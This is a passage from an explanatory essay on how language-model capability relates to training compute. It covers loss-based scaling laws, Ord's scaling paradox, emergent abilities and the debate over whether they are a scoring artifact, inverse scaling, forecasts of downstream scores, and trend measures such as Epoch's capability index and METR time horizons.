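The average loss also weights each skill by how often it is used, regardless of its value. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a million, and learning it raises the probability of the right token from 0.1% to 90%. That lowers the average loss by 0.0000068 nats. If commas are one token in 20, raising the probability of a correct comma from 80% to 82% lowers the loss by about 180 times as much. Near Chinchilla's scale, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 0.07 nats, roughly 10,000 times the contribution of the rare skill. A model could therefore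 gain or lose a very valuable ability without a visible change in the loss curve.

If the quantization model is right, rarer skills also take more compute to learn. With an exponent of 0.083, a skill that is ten times rarer requires ten times the data and 8.4 times the parameters, or about 84 times the compute. Developers can avoid much of that increase by adding text that uses the skill, which changes the training method as well as the amount of hardware.

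A model's progress may also not show in its performance until it is nearly complete. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually learned useful internal features while their performance stayed poor, then suddenly mastered the task.

### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the scaling laws, usually cited as a success, are evidence of very poor returns. He defined accuracy as 1/loss, so under OpenAI's exponent of 0.05 the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of its size, but that power is rarely above 3. Under DeepMind's curve, the compute required grows even faster with accuracy, because the curve flattens.

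Ord also cites evidence other than loss. OpenAI's o1 model answered more questions correctly on a mathematics contest for strong high school students as compute increased, but accuracy rose in a straight line only against the logarithm of compute. Each equal gain therefore required multiplying compute by the same factor, as in the fizzle argument. GPT-3 was clearly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 better than GPT-3, but each used about 70 times as much compute as the one before. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, but Ord thinks they have not changed how steeply the required compute rises as results improve.

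Ord does not conclude that scaling was a mistake, since companies could afford to increase spending enormously and systems that replaced much human labor would repay it. He also allows that real-world effects may grow much faster than the technical measures. Progress over time can be rapid even when progress per unit of resource is poor. Lu gives a formula for this that assumes a fixed annual energy budget. If computing efficiency doubles every 16 months, cumulative compute after ten years is about 350 times the initial amount, compared with 11 times if efficiency stays constant. With an exponent of 0.178, the larger amount removes about 65% of the reducible loss and the smaller about 35%.

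The 20th power depends heavily on using 1/loss as the measure. The table compares several measures for the same tenfold increase in compute, using the refitted DeepMind formula with its floor of 1.817 nats.

| Measure | 10^23 operations | 10^24 operations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, in nats | 2.032 | 1.960 | −3.6% |
| Ord's accuracy, 1/loss | 0.492 | 0.510 | +3.7% |
| Average probability of the right token | 13.1% | 14.1% | +7.5% |
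| Loss above the floor, in nats | 0.215 | 0.143 | −34% |
| 1/(loss above the floor) | 4.65 | 7.02 | +51% |

On Ord's scale, a perfect predictor of text would score 0.55, only 8% more than the model trained with 10^24 operations, so even a far more capable model could barely improve the score. On the last row's scale, compute grows as roughly the 5.6th power of performance, which is steep but far below the 20th. None of these scales measures usefulness, and choosing between them is like choosing between Elo and γ in chess. Ord's evidence from mathematics questions is harder to dismiss, because people want correct answers.

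### What "diminishing" should mean

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen objects to how critics use the word "diminishing". In his note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, he reserves it for results worse than the known power laws predict. He explained the point in November 2024 in a comment on the economist Scott Sumner's Econlib post *the importance of diminishing returns*. Sumner doubted that someone who had absorbed 10 good economics textbooks would know even twice as much after reading 100 more, and he cited reports that a new OpenAI model had fallen short of expectations. Gwern replied that returns had diminished from the start, and that developers had measured the decline and used it to design their models.

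He thought the reports mattered only if something had gone wrong beyond the predicted decline, and he listed several possibilities. The model might predict text less well than expected from the scaling law. It might predict text as well as expected but fail to improve on tests, or improve on tests without becoming more useful. Or the company might have increased compute only 10-fold, when the earlier leaps had taken increases of about 100-fold.

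This is a sensible way to check a forecast, but it does not answer Ord's question of how large the returns are, because a scaling law can accurately predict poor returns. For an AI system that reinvests its gains, the size of the return matters more than whether it matched the forecast.

### Chains of steps

A different reply is that small gains in accuracy can be worth a lot in long tasks. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, a single error ruins it, and each step has the same independent chance ε of going wrong. The length of chain that a system completes half the time is

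n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − ε)

With an error rate of 1%, n is about 69 steps, and with 0.1%, it is about 693. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore lets the system complete chains ten times as long.

The argument works well against graphs of percentage accuracy. If each tenfold increase in compute adds three points, accuracy might go from 93% to 96% to 99%, the kind of straight line that Ord considers a poor return. The corresponding chain lengths would be about 10, 17 and 69 steps, so the return would accelerate.

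This argument is weaker against the 20th power, because 1/loss is already a reciprocal and chain length is roughly proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the error rate. If the error rate fell as compute to the power −0.178, as the removable loss does, making the chain ten times as long would take about 400,000 times the compute. The token loss also cannot simply be used as ε. A model that gives the right token an average probability of 14% is not wrong 86% of the time, since many other words would often have done as well.

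Relaxing the assumption of independent errors changes the length of task a system can complete, but does not necessarily change how that length grows as error rates fall. Suppose the error rate is 0.1% per step on half of all tasks and 1.9% on the other half, which still averages 1%. The system then completes half of its tasks at a length of about 115 steps, compared with 69 steps if the error rate is 1% on every task. If both error rates fall to a tenth of their original values, that length still grows tenfold.

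A fall in average error is an even less reliable guide to performance on long tasks when it leaves out the steps that cause the failures. Suppose every hundredth step is harder, and the system gets it wrong 60% of the time. Cutting the error rate on ordinary steps from 1% to 0.1% would then lengthen the chain from 69 steps to 99, and no further improvement on ordinary steps could lengthen it beyond that.

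The assumption that errors are fatal is the least realistic, since people and programs can check their work. If a system with a 1% error rate catches and repairs 90% of its mistakes, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and it reaches 693 steps without any gain in basic accuracy. If a better model halves the error rate to 0.5% and catches and repairs 95% of its mistakes, it reaches about 2,770 steps, four times as many.

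But correction can also make further gains in accuracy matter little. A programmer whose tests catch every error only has to repeat the failed step. If each repeat takes as long as the original step, a 1% error rate makes the job about 1% longer, and cutting the rate to 0.1% saves only about 0.9% of the time. When a single mistake is fatal, as with an irreversible payment, the same tenfold reduction in errors allows a chain of steps about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

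## Experiments that compare loss with performance on tasks

To test directly whether a lower loss makes a language model more capable, researchers take models whose loss they know and test them on downstream tasks, which are things people want done, such as answering exam questions. Most of these experiments use few-shot prompting, in which the model is given a few solved examples and then answers a new question without further training. A model that guesses on a multiple-choice test with four options scores about 25%, so a score of 25% indicates no ability.

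### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected results from five families of models on tasks where scores stayed near chance as the models grew and then rose well above it. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Someone extrapolating only from the smaller models' scores would have predicted no progress on these tasks.

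| Task | Models | Training compute at which the ability appeared | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing toxic comments | Gopher | 1.3 × 10^22 | 7.1 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 175 billion |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 175 billion |
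| TruthfulQA, questions chosen to mislead GPT-3 | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 | 280 billion |
| Word in Context, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 540 billion |

These figures show only roughly where the change happened. The largest GPT-3 model took about 13 times as much compute to train as the next largest, so the ability to do arithmetic with longer numbers could have appeared anywhere in between, and a fairly gradual rise would look like a jump.

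The Word in Context test is an example of a forecast going wrong. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given one solved example, and OpenAI's researchers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause. They suggested trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM reads text in only one direction, as GPT-3 does, but it scored above chance at 540 billion parameters, with about nine times the compute of its 62-billion-parameter version.

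Some techniques also help only models above a certain size. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, did better than ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10^23 operations or more. Training on tasks phrased as instructions made models with up to 8 billion parameters worse at new tasks, and helped only at about 10^23 operations. Both are measured examples of what Yudkowsky had expected, that a better algorithm would help more on a bigger computer. But another team soon got the benefit of instruction training from smaller models with a different design, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower such thresholds in general.

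### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers create most of these jumps by the way they score answers. If a model's loss on each token of an answer is ℓ nats, its chance of getting one token right is e^(−ℓ). An answer of n tokens counts as correct only if every token is right, and if the errors are independent, the chance of that is

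accuracy = (e^(−ℓ))^n = e^(−nℓ)

Suppose that making a model ten times larger halves its loss on the answer tokens (a rate chosen to keep the numbers simple), and that each answer has five tokens.

| Relative model size | Loss per answer token, nats | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
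| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and the next model would get about two right. The ability would seem to appear at a relative size of 100, even though the loss fell by the same factor at every step and the number of wrong tokens fell steadily.

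Schaeffer and his co-authors tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying pairs of two-digit numbers and adding pairs of four-digit numbers. When only a perfect answer counted, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. They then scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn an answer into the right one, and performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under the strict scoring.

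Accuracy in these tests also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, which matches the earlier calculation for tasks where one wrong step ruins the result. But the experiment stopped at five digits and did not let the models check their work, so it is weak evidence about jobs with hundreds of steps.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a public collection of over 200 tests. Sudden gains appeared under at most five of its 39 preferred scoring methods. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two of them, exact match with the right answer and multiple-choice questions scored as right or wrong. For LaMDA, a Google model, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers used a score that depends on the probability given to each option. They also produced a jump on purpose by applying a pass-or-fail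 score to networks that reconstruct small photographs.

The argument explains how smooth progress can look sudden, but the sudden gain still matters to someone who needs every digit of a sum to be right. For that person, the model goes from useless to useful over a short range of sizes. The argument also relies on the loss on the answers, which can behave very differently from the average loss on ordinary text that scaling laws describe.

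Wei and colleagues had already measured the loss on correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks. The loss fell as model size increased, even among small models whose scores were still near chance, as the scoring argument implies. But they could not use it to predict the size at which the scores would start to rise.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a further complication with multiple-choice tests to the probability a model gives to wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 10% and no other option more than 5%, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the right option 20% but one wrong option 25%, so it gets the question wrong, even though its loss on the right answer is lower (1.6 nats rather than 2.3). A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong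 options change.

### Tasks that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports a case where jumps in performance remained under gradual scores, which is evidence that scoring does not create all of them. The team, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and gave the copies 12 tests, six in each language. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

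Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they had reached that loss by being larger or by training on more text. On eight of the tests, which covered trivia, reading comprehension, common sense and working out what pronouns refer to, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The correlation between loss and score on the English trivia test was −0.99.

The other four tests were two collections of exam questions, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models of all sizes scored at chance on these tests until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed gradually. The 28 smaller models all stayed near chance, so anyone forecasting from them alone would have predicted no improvement.

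A threshold like this makes the gains from added hardware very uneven. Suppose a developer's loss has a floor of 1.8 nats and an exponent for compute of 0.178, close to the refitted DeepMind values, and the current model is at 2.4. Reaching 2.2 takes about ten times the compute. The exam scores would not change until the developer had used nearly all of that compute, while the trivia scores would improve throughout.

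Du and colleagues then scored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability that the models gave to the right option, a gradual measure, and the flat stretch remained. They also tried the Brier score, the measure that had removed LaMDA's jumps. It adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. This score improved even while the loss was above 2.2, but they explained that the improvement need not reflect any knowledge. A model that gives each of four options 25% has a Brier score of 0.75. A model that puts 70% on an option picked at random and splits the rest evenly averages 1.02, so it can improve by about a quarter just by becoming less confident.

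This weakens the LaMDA evidence somewhat, since part of that smooth improvement may also have come from falling overconfidence. It leaves the scoring explanation open for the mathematics problems, because Du and colleagues applied gradual scores only to the exams, and one wrong step in a mathematics problem can make the final answer wrong. The figure of 2.2 is also specific to their text and their way of dividing it into tokens, since models trained on other text have losses on a different scale.

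Smaller experiments also find abrupt changes, even with measures that can change gradually. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports several abrupt changes that coincide, including changes in word length and vocabulary.

An abrupt change may still be predictable from inside the model. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting points, and tracked when each learned induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. Induction depends on a simpler component that looks at the preceding token. When this component formed predicted the order in which the models learned induction almost perfectly, typically 975 training steps ahead, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on the training loss predicted the order equally well, but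 only 50 steps ahead. In a separate test, the component also formed in ten runs where induction could not develop. Relying on the component alone therefore gave ten false alarms, and Howe had to add further conditions to avoid them.

This method works only for abilities whose internal parts researchers have identified, and nobody has identified them for most of what large models do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still disagree on how unpredictable these jumps are and do not yet know whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

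### Equal loss, unequal ability

The finding that models with equal loss have equal ability has exceptions. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) took models with the same loss, trained them further on particular tasks (fine-tuning), and found that their performance differed in three situations. Models that kept training after their loss had stopped falling still tended to get better at the tasks. Larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss. Models trained in the standard way also did better than models the team had deliberately trained to transfer badly.

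Their explanation is that many parameter settings give almost the same loss, and ordinary training tends to find settings that are also useful for other tasks. If so, the loss curve can understate the benefit of added compute, because a longer run or a larger model can bring gains that do not appear in the loss.

Du and colleagues replied that this theory applies only when models are close to the lowest possible loss, while large language models are usually far from it. They also tested their models by prompting, without fine-tuning. The reply may hold less well for larger models, because under the refitted DeepMind formula a model trained with 10^24 operations is already within about 0.14 nats of the lowest possible loss.

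Network design might matter too. Du and colleagues cite work by Yi Tay and co-authors, who found that models with different designs but the same loss could perform differently after fine-tuning. But *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that models trained on the same text to equal loss had similar abilities, even when the researchers varied the architecture at random. The curve relating loss to ability differed greatly between tasks, and on some tasks a lower loss did not always bring a better score.

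Changing the training text breaks the relationship between loss and task performance much more clearly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on C4, a collection of English web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. When they measured every model's loss on C4, the two groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed to do much better on HellaSwag than RedPajama models with the same loss. C4 contains little code, so a model trained on it can predict code badly and still do well on everyday English.

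On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed the ranking of the training texts. Training on RedPajama looked better when loss was measured on C4, and training on C4 looked better when loss was measured on code. A statement such as "a loss of 2.0 gives a score of 60%" is therefore incomplete without both the training text and the text used to measure the loss.

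*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports experiments on networks with up to 204 million parameters, trained on chemical data rather than ordinary language. Loss fell steadily as model size and data increased, but in some settings it did not predict how well the networks performed on other tasks.

### Tasks where larger models do worse

A falling loss can even come with falling scores. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest with a large prize pool for tasks on which larger language models do worse, and collected 11 of them. They identified four likely causes:

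- The model repeats text it has memorized and ignores an instruction to change it.
- It imitates undesirable patterns in its training text.
- The task contains an easier problem that the model solves in place of the real one.
- The solved examples in the prompt are correct but misleading.

All four are compatible with better prediction. A model trained to continue human writing lowers its loss by predicting the common mistakes in that writing, and a larger model can learn to reproduce them more accurately.

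*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the 11 tasks, scores fell with size and then rose again in still larger models. This could happen if middle-sized models can solve only the easier problem and answer that instead, while the largest ones can solve the real one. Adding a single solved example to the prompt turned the decline into a U-shape or a flat line on all of the tasks, and letting the model write out its reasoning produced steady improvement on many of the U-shaped ones. Extending the early decline would have given a wrong forecast, just as extending a flat line does when an ability appears later.

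Among more recent models, larger ones still do worse than smaller ones on a small share of questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 such problems, which make up between 4% and 11% of each benchmark. On these problems, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48% to 68%, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41% to 54%. The researchers chose the problems because larger models failed them, which exaggerates the gap, since some of those failures must be due to chance. The pattern also appears in three other families of models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

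Extra compute can worsen a model's performance when it is used to answer questions, as well as when it is used in training. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which accuracy falls when models spend more compute on each answer. Researchers design such tasks to find failures, so the results cannot show how often extra compute lowers accuracy in ordinary use. They do show that a lower average loss does not guarantee better performance on every task.

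### Forecasting scores from smaller runs

Developers want to know how well a model will perform before they pay to train it. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute and no results from the run itself. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the prediction was highly accurate. OpenAI fitted a power law with a lower limit on loss to models trained by the same method as GPT-4, and these are the most favorable conditions for a scaling law.

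In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) predicted loss from compute, then error rates on tasks from loss. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. Many were over-trained, meaning they were trained on far more text than is compute-optimal for their size. Over-training raised the loss for a given amount of compute but hardly changed the exponent relating loss to compute, so developers who choose smaller models because they are cheaper to run still get about the same proportional return from added compute.

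The formula for the average error rate over a set of tasks was

error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

where L is the loss and the team fitted ε, k and γ to the results. Each reduction in loss lowers the error by more than the one before. With γ at 1, going from 2.1 to 2.0 nats helps about 2.5 times as much as going from 3.0 to 2.9. But the loss itself falls more and more slowly as compute grows, and because it has a floor, the formula also gives an error rate that no amount of compute can improve on with the same text.

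Gadre and colleagues tested the method by predicting the results of a model with 6.9 billion parameters from runs that used one-twentieth of its compute. The table gives the difference between the predicted and actual error rates as a percentage of the actual rate.

| Training text | ARC-Easy, science questions | LAMBADA, last word of a passage | OpenBookQA, science questions | HellaSwag, common sense | Average error over 17 tasks |
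|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

The averages were far more predictable than scores on individual tasks, because irregularities in single tasks partly cancel out. But some of the accuracy must be luck, because the prediction error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.6% when the team left out the largest of the small models, which had 1.4 billion parameters. The team had also kept only the 17 of 46 tasks on which a model with 154 million parameters already scored at least 10 points above chance. This excluded tasks on which scores stay flat for a long time, including MMLU.

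Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried to predict performance on individual tasks, which is harder. They trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used them to forecast the scores of two much larger models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. Training all 16 small models took about 1% of the compute used to train the two large ones.

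They used each model's loss on the correct answers to the test questions instead of its average loss on ordinary text. They predicted this task loss from model size and the amount of training text with a formula like DeepMind's, then converted it into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. As task loss falls, accuracy on this curve stays near chance at first, then rises, and levels off near a perfect score. The small models were too weak to show the top of the curve on some tasks, so the team added an artificial point with a loss of zero and an accuracy of 100%.

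On four of the eight tasks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points for both large models. The average error across all eight was about 4 points. Predictions of accuracy made directly from model size and the amount of training text, without using the loss, were off by more than 30 points on average. The loss therefore carries a good deal of information about ability, at least when measured on the right material.

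The best text on which to measure loss varied across models and tasks. For the 13-billion-parameter model, task loss predicted MMLU accuracy to within 0.7%, compared with 5% for loss on ordinary web text. For the 7-billion-parameter model on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, the forecast from task loss was off by 17% and the forecast from web-text loss by only 1.4%. Forecasts tended to be worse on tasks where a small model's results fluctuated from one saved copy to the next, so developers have some warning of which forecasts to distrust.

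Bhagia and colleagues could forecast MMLU from such small models partly because they compared the probabilities a model gave to the text of each possible answer. When models must instead choose a letter from a list of options, they show no ability until they have several billion parameters. Some of the flat stretch in exam scores may therefore come from the format rather than missing knowledge. Format cannot fully explain the threshold in Zhipu's experiments, however, because the reading test RACE used a similar format there and scores on it improved from the start.

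*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that measuring task loss requires a closed set of answers, which an exam has. This limitation matters more for demanding work, because a request to design an experiment or write a long program has many good answers, most of which nobody has written down.

### How often the forecasts fail

Lourie and colleagues took the 46 tasks that Gadre's team had tested and sorted them by how scores changed as loss fell. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved along a curve regular enough to extrapolate. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, fluctuated heavily, showed no trend or suddenly increased.

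That count probably overstates how often forecasts would fail for large models. Most of the models had fewer than 1.5 billion parameters, and a test too hard for all of them shows no trend, even if it would be useful at a larger scale. The count still applies to forecasters' situation, since they have only the small models to go by.

The pattern on a task can also depend on details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of another project on ten tasks both had used. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell irregularly in one project and followed a clean curve in the other, possibly because the two offered different numbers of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second project, but only because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Better experiments might remove some of these failures,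 and Lourie and colleagues allow that forecasting could become routine as techniques improve.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained to predict scores from a model's past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's forecasts were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for an S-shaped curve, and it also worked on families of models it was not trained on. Because the network needs a record of earlier scores, it is better suited to predicting the rest of a training run than to predicting the scores of a model whose training has not started.

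Other researchers have had success without using loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which accuracy often followed a simple power law in training compute, whereas direct prediction failed in Bhagia's tests. It also notes that training after the main run, for example on instructions or on people's preferences between answers, can change scores substantially without changing the compute used for the main run. The loss from the main run does not reflect these gains.

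Loss predicts ability best when one developer keeps the training text and method fixed and forecasts average performance on tasks that small models can already partly do. Under those conditions, forecasts came within a few percentage points of the actual scores for models that used 20 to 75 times as much compute as all the small runs together. The error can be many times larger for a single task, and if small models still score at chance on a task, their scores don't indicate how much more compute is needed to do better. Models trained on different text can have the same loss but differ in ability.

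## Comparisons across released models

Researchers outside the companies can also study how much added hardware improves capability by comparing models that developers have already released. They need a test score for each model and an estimate of its training compute, which they can calculate from the number of parameters and training tokens. This method covers much larger models than outsiders could afford to train, and it measures performance on tasks instead of loss. But two released models usually differ in much more than compute.

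### Pooling models from different developers

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen fitted curves of scores on benchmarks, or standard tests, against training compute. He used public models from different families, each a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues cite his work as evidence that scores follow a rough S-shape as compute grows. They also cite his warning that forecasts are especially hard before models reach the steep part of the curve, which is consistent with the flat stretches in the controlled experiments.

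Some model families get more ability out of the same compute than others, which complicates pooling their results. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried to allow for this. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills, then looked for a few combinations of scores that accounted for most of the differences between models. A single weighted average of all the tests accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, so a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others. Adding two more combinations, which emphasized reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

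Within each family, this general ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

ability = θ × log(C) + ν

Each family has its own θ, which sets how fast ability grows with compute C, and its own ν, which sets the starting level. On this scale the return to hardware is logarithmic, as it is for chess on the Elo scale. The lines fitted well, with R² above 0.9, but open families usually have only three to five sizes. A straight line through so few points will often fit well as long as the scores rise, so the good fit cannot rule out a curve.

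Ruan and colleagues then tested whether weaker models could be used to predict the performance of stronger ones. They fitted their curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Meta's smallest Llama 2 model (8.4 × 10^22 operations) and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. For arithmetic they used a lower limit. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers, the scores followed smooth S-curves, and the forecasts were accurate even when the weaker models scored only slightly above chance. They published their curves in May 2024 and found four months later that the curves also predicted the scores of 20 newer models well. In a separate test, they predicted GPT-4's performance on tasks that take many rounds of action, using the results of much weaker models.

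However, these forecasts start from a model's scores on simpler tests. Forecasts based on training compute instead were much worse. The method works well for predicting what else an existing model can do, but it helps less with deciding how much hardware to buy for a new one, unless the new model belongs to a family with a known θ and ν.

Compute estimates can also omit a significant part of the compute used to produce a model. Microsoft's Phi models looked unusually efficient, but much of their training text was generated by other models, and the estimates did not count the compute used to generate it.

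### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks become useless for comparison once the best models all score near 100%, which often takes only a year or two. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch's formula for benchmark scores has the same form as the Elo formula, with the benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

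A test's slope determines how much a gain in ECI raises the expected score. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. Going from an ECI of 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The ECI scale has no natural zero or unit, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

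| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

According to Epoch AI, the leading models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year.

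The speed-up appears in other measures too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports faster progress on three of four measures. Two of the three depend heavily on mathematics and programming, and the third, the ECI, also includes many tests in those fields. Programs can check answers in both fields, which makes them well suited to training by trial and error. Epoch did not find a speed-up on the fourth measure, an index based on WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for that index, so it could have missed a change.

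A single number also hides specialization. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI, found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

### Time horizons

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale that is easier to interpret. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. They then estimated each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much sooner than a person would.

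GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and OpenAI's o3, released two years later, about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace from 2024. They attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, reasoning and tool use. This fits the earlier arithmetic about chains of steps, in which a small drop in uncorrected errors can make the chain much longer.

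*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data on 228 tasks, found that the time a task takes humans is, overall, a good guide to how hard it is for AI, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. A doubling of the time horizon within that range may therefore represent a different gain in ability from a doubling elsewhere.

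METR is running out of tasks long enough to measure the most capable models. In May 2026, it listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Like METR, *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, leaves such models out of its trend line. The trend is therefore based on models below the level recent systems have reached, and the study describes its dates for week-long and month-long tasks as extrapolations.

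The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. A fixed gain in capability therefore multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor, much as a fixed gain in Elo multiplies playing strength γ. Here again, whether progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on the scale used to measure it.

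### Why GPT-5 breaks the curve

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that the compute of the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. The ECI and the time horizon have also risen, but the slope of either one against training compute would not measure the return to hardware. GPT-5 shows why, since it used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5.

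Each earlier GPT generation used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that continuing this pattern would have required about 10^27 operations for GPT-5. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 instead used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though its ECI is 12 points higher. A line through those two models would therefore show capability falling as compute increases.

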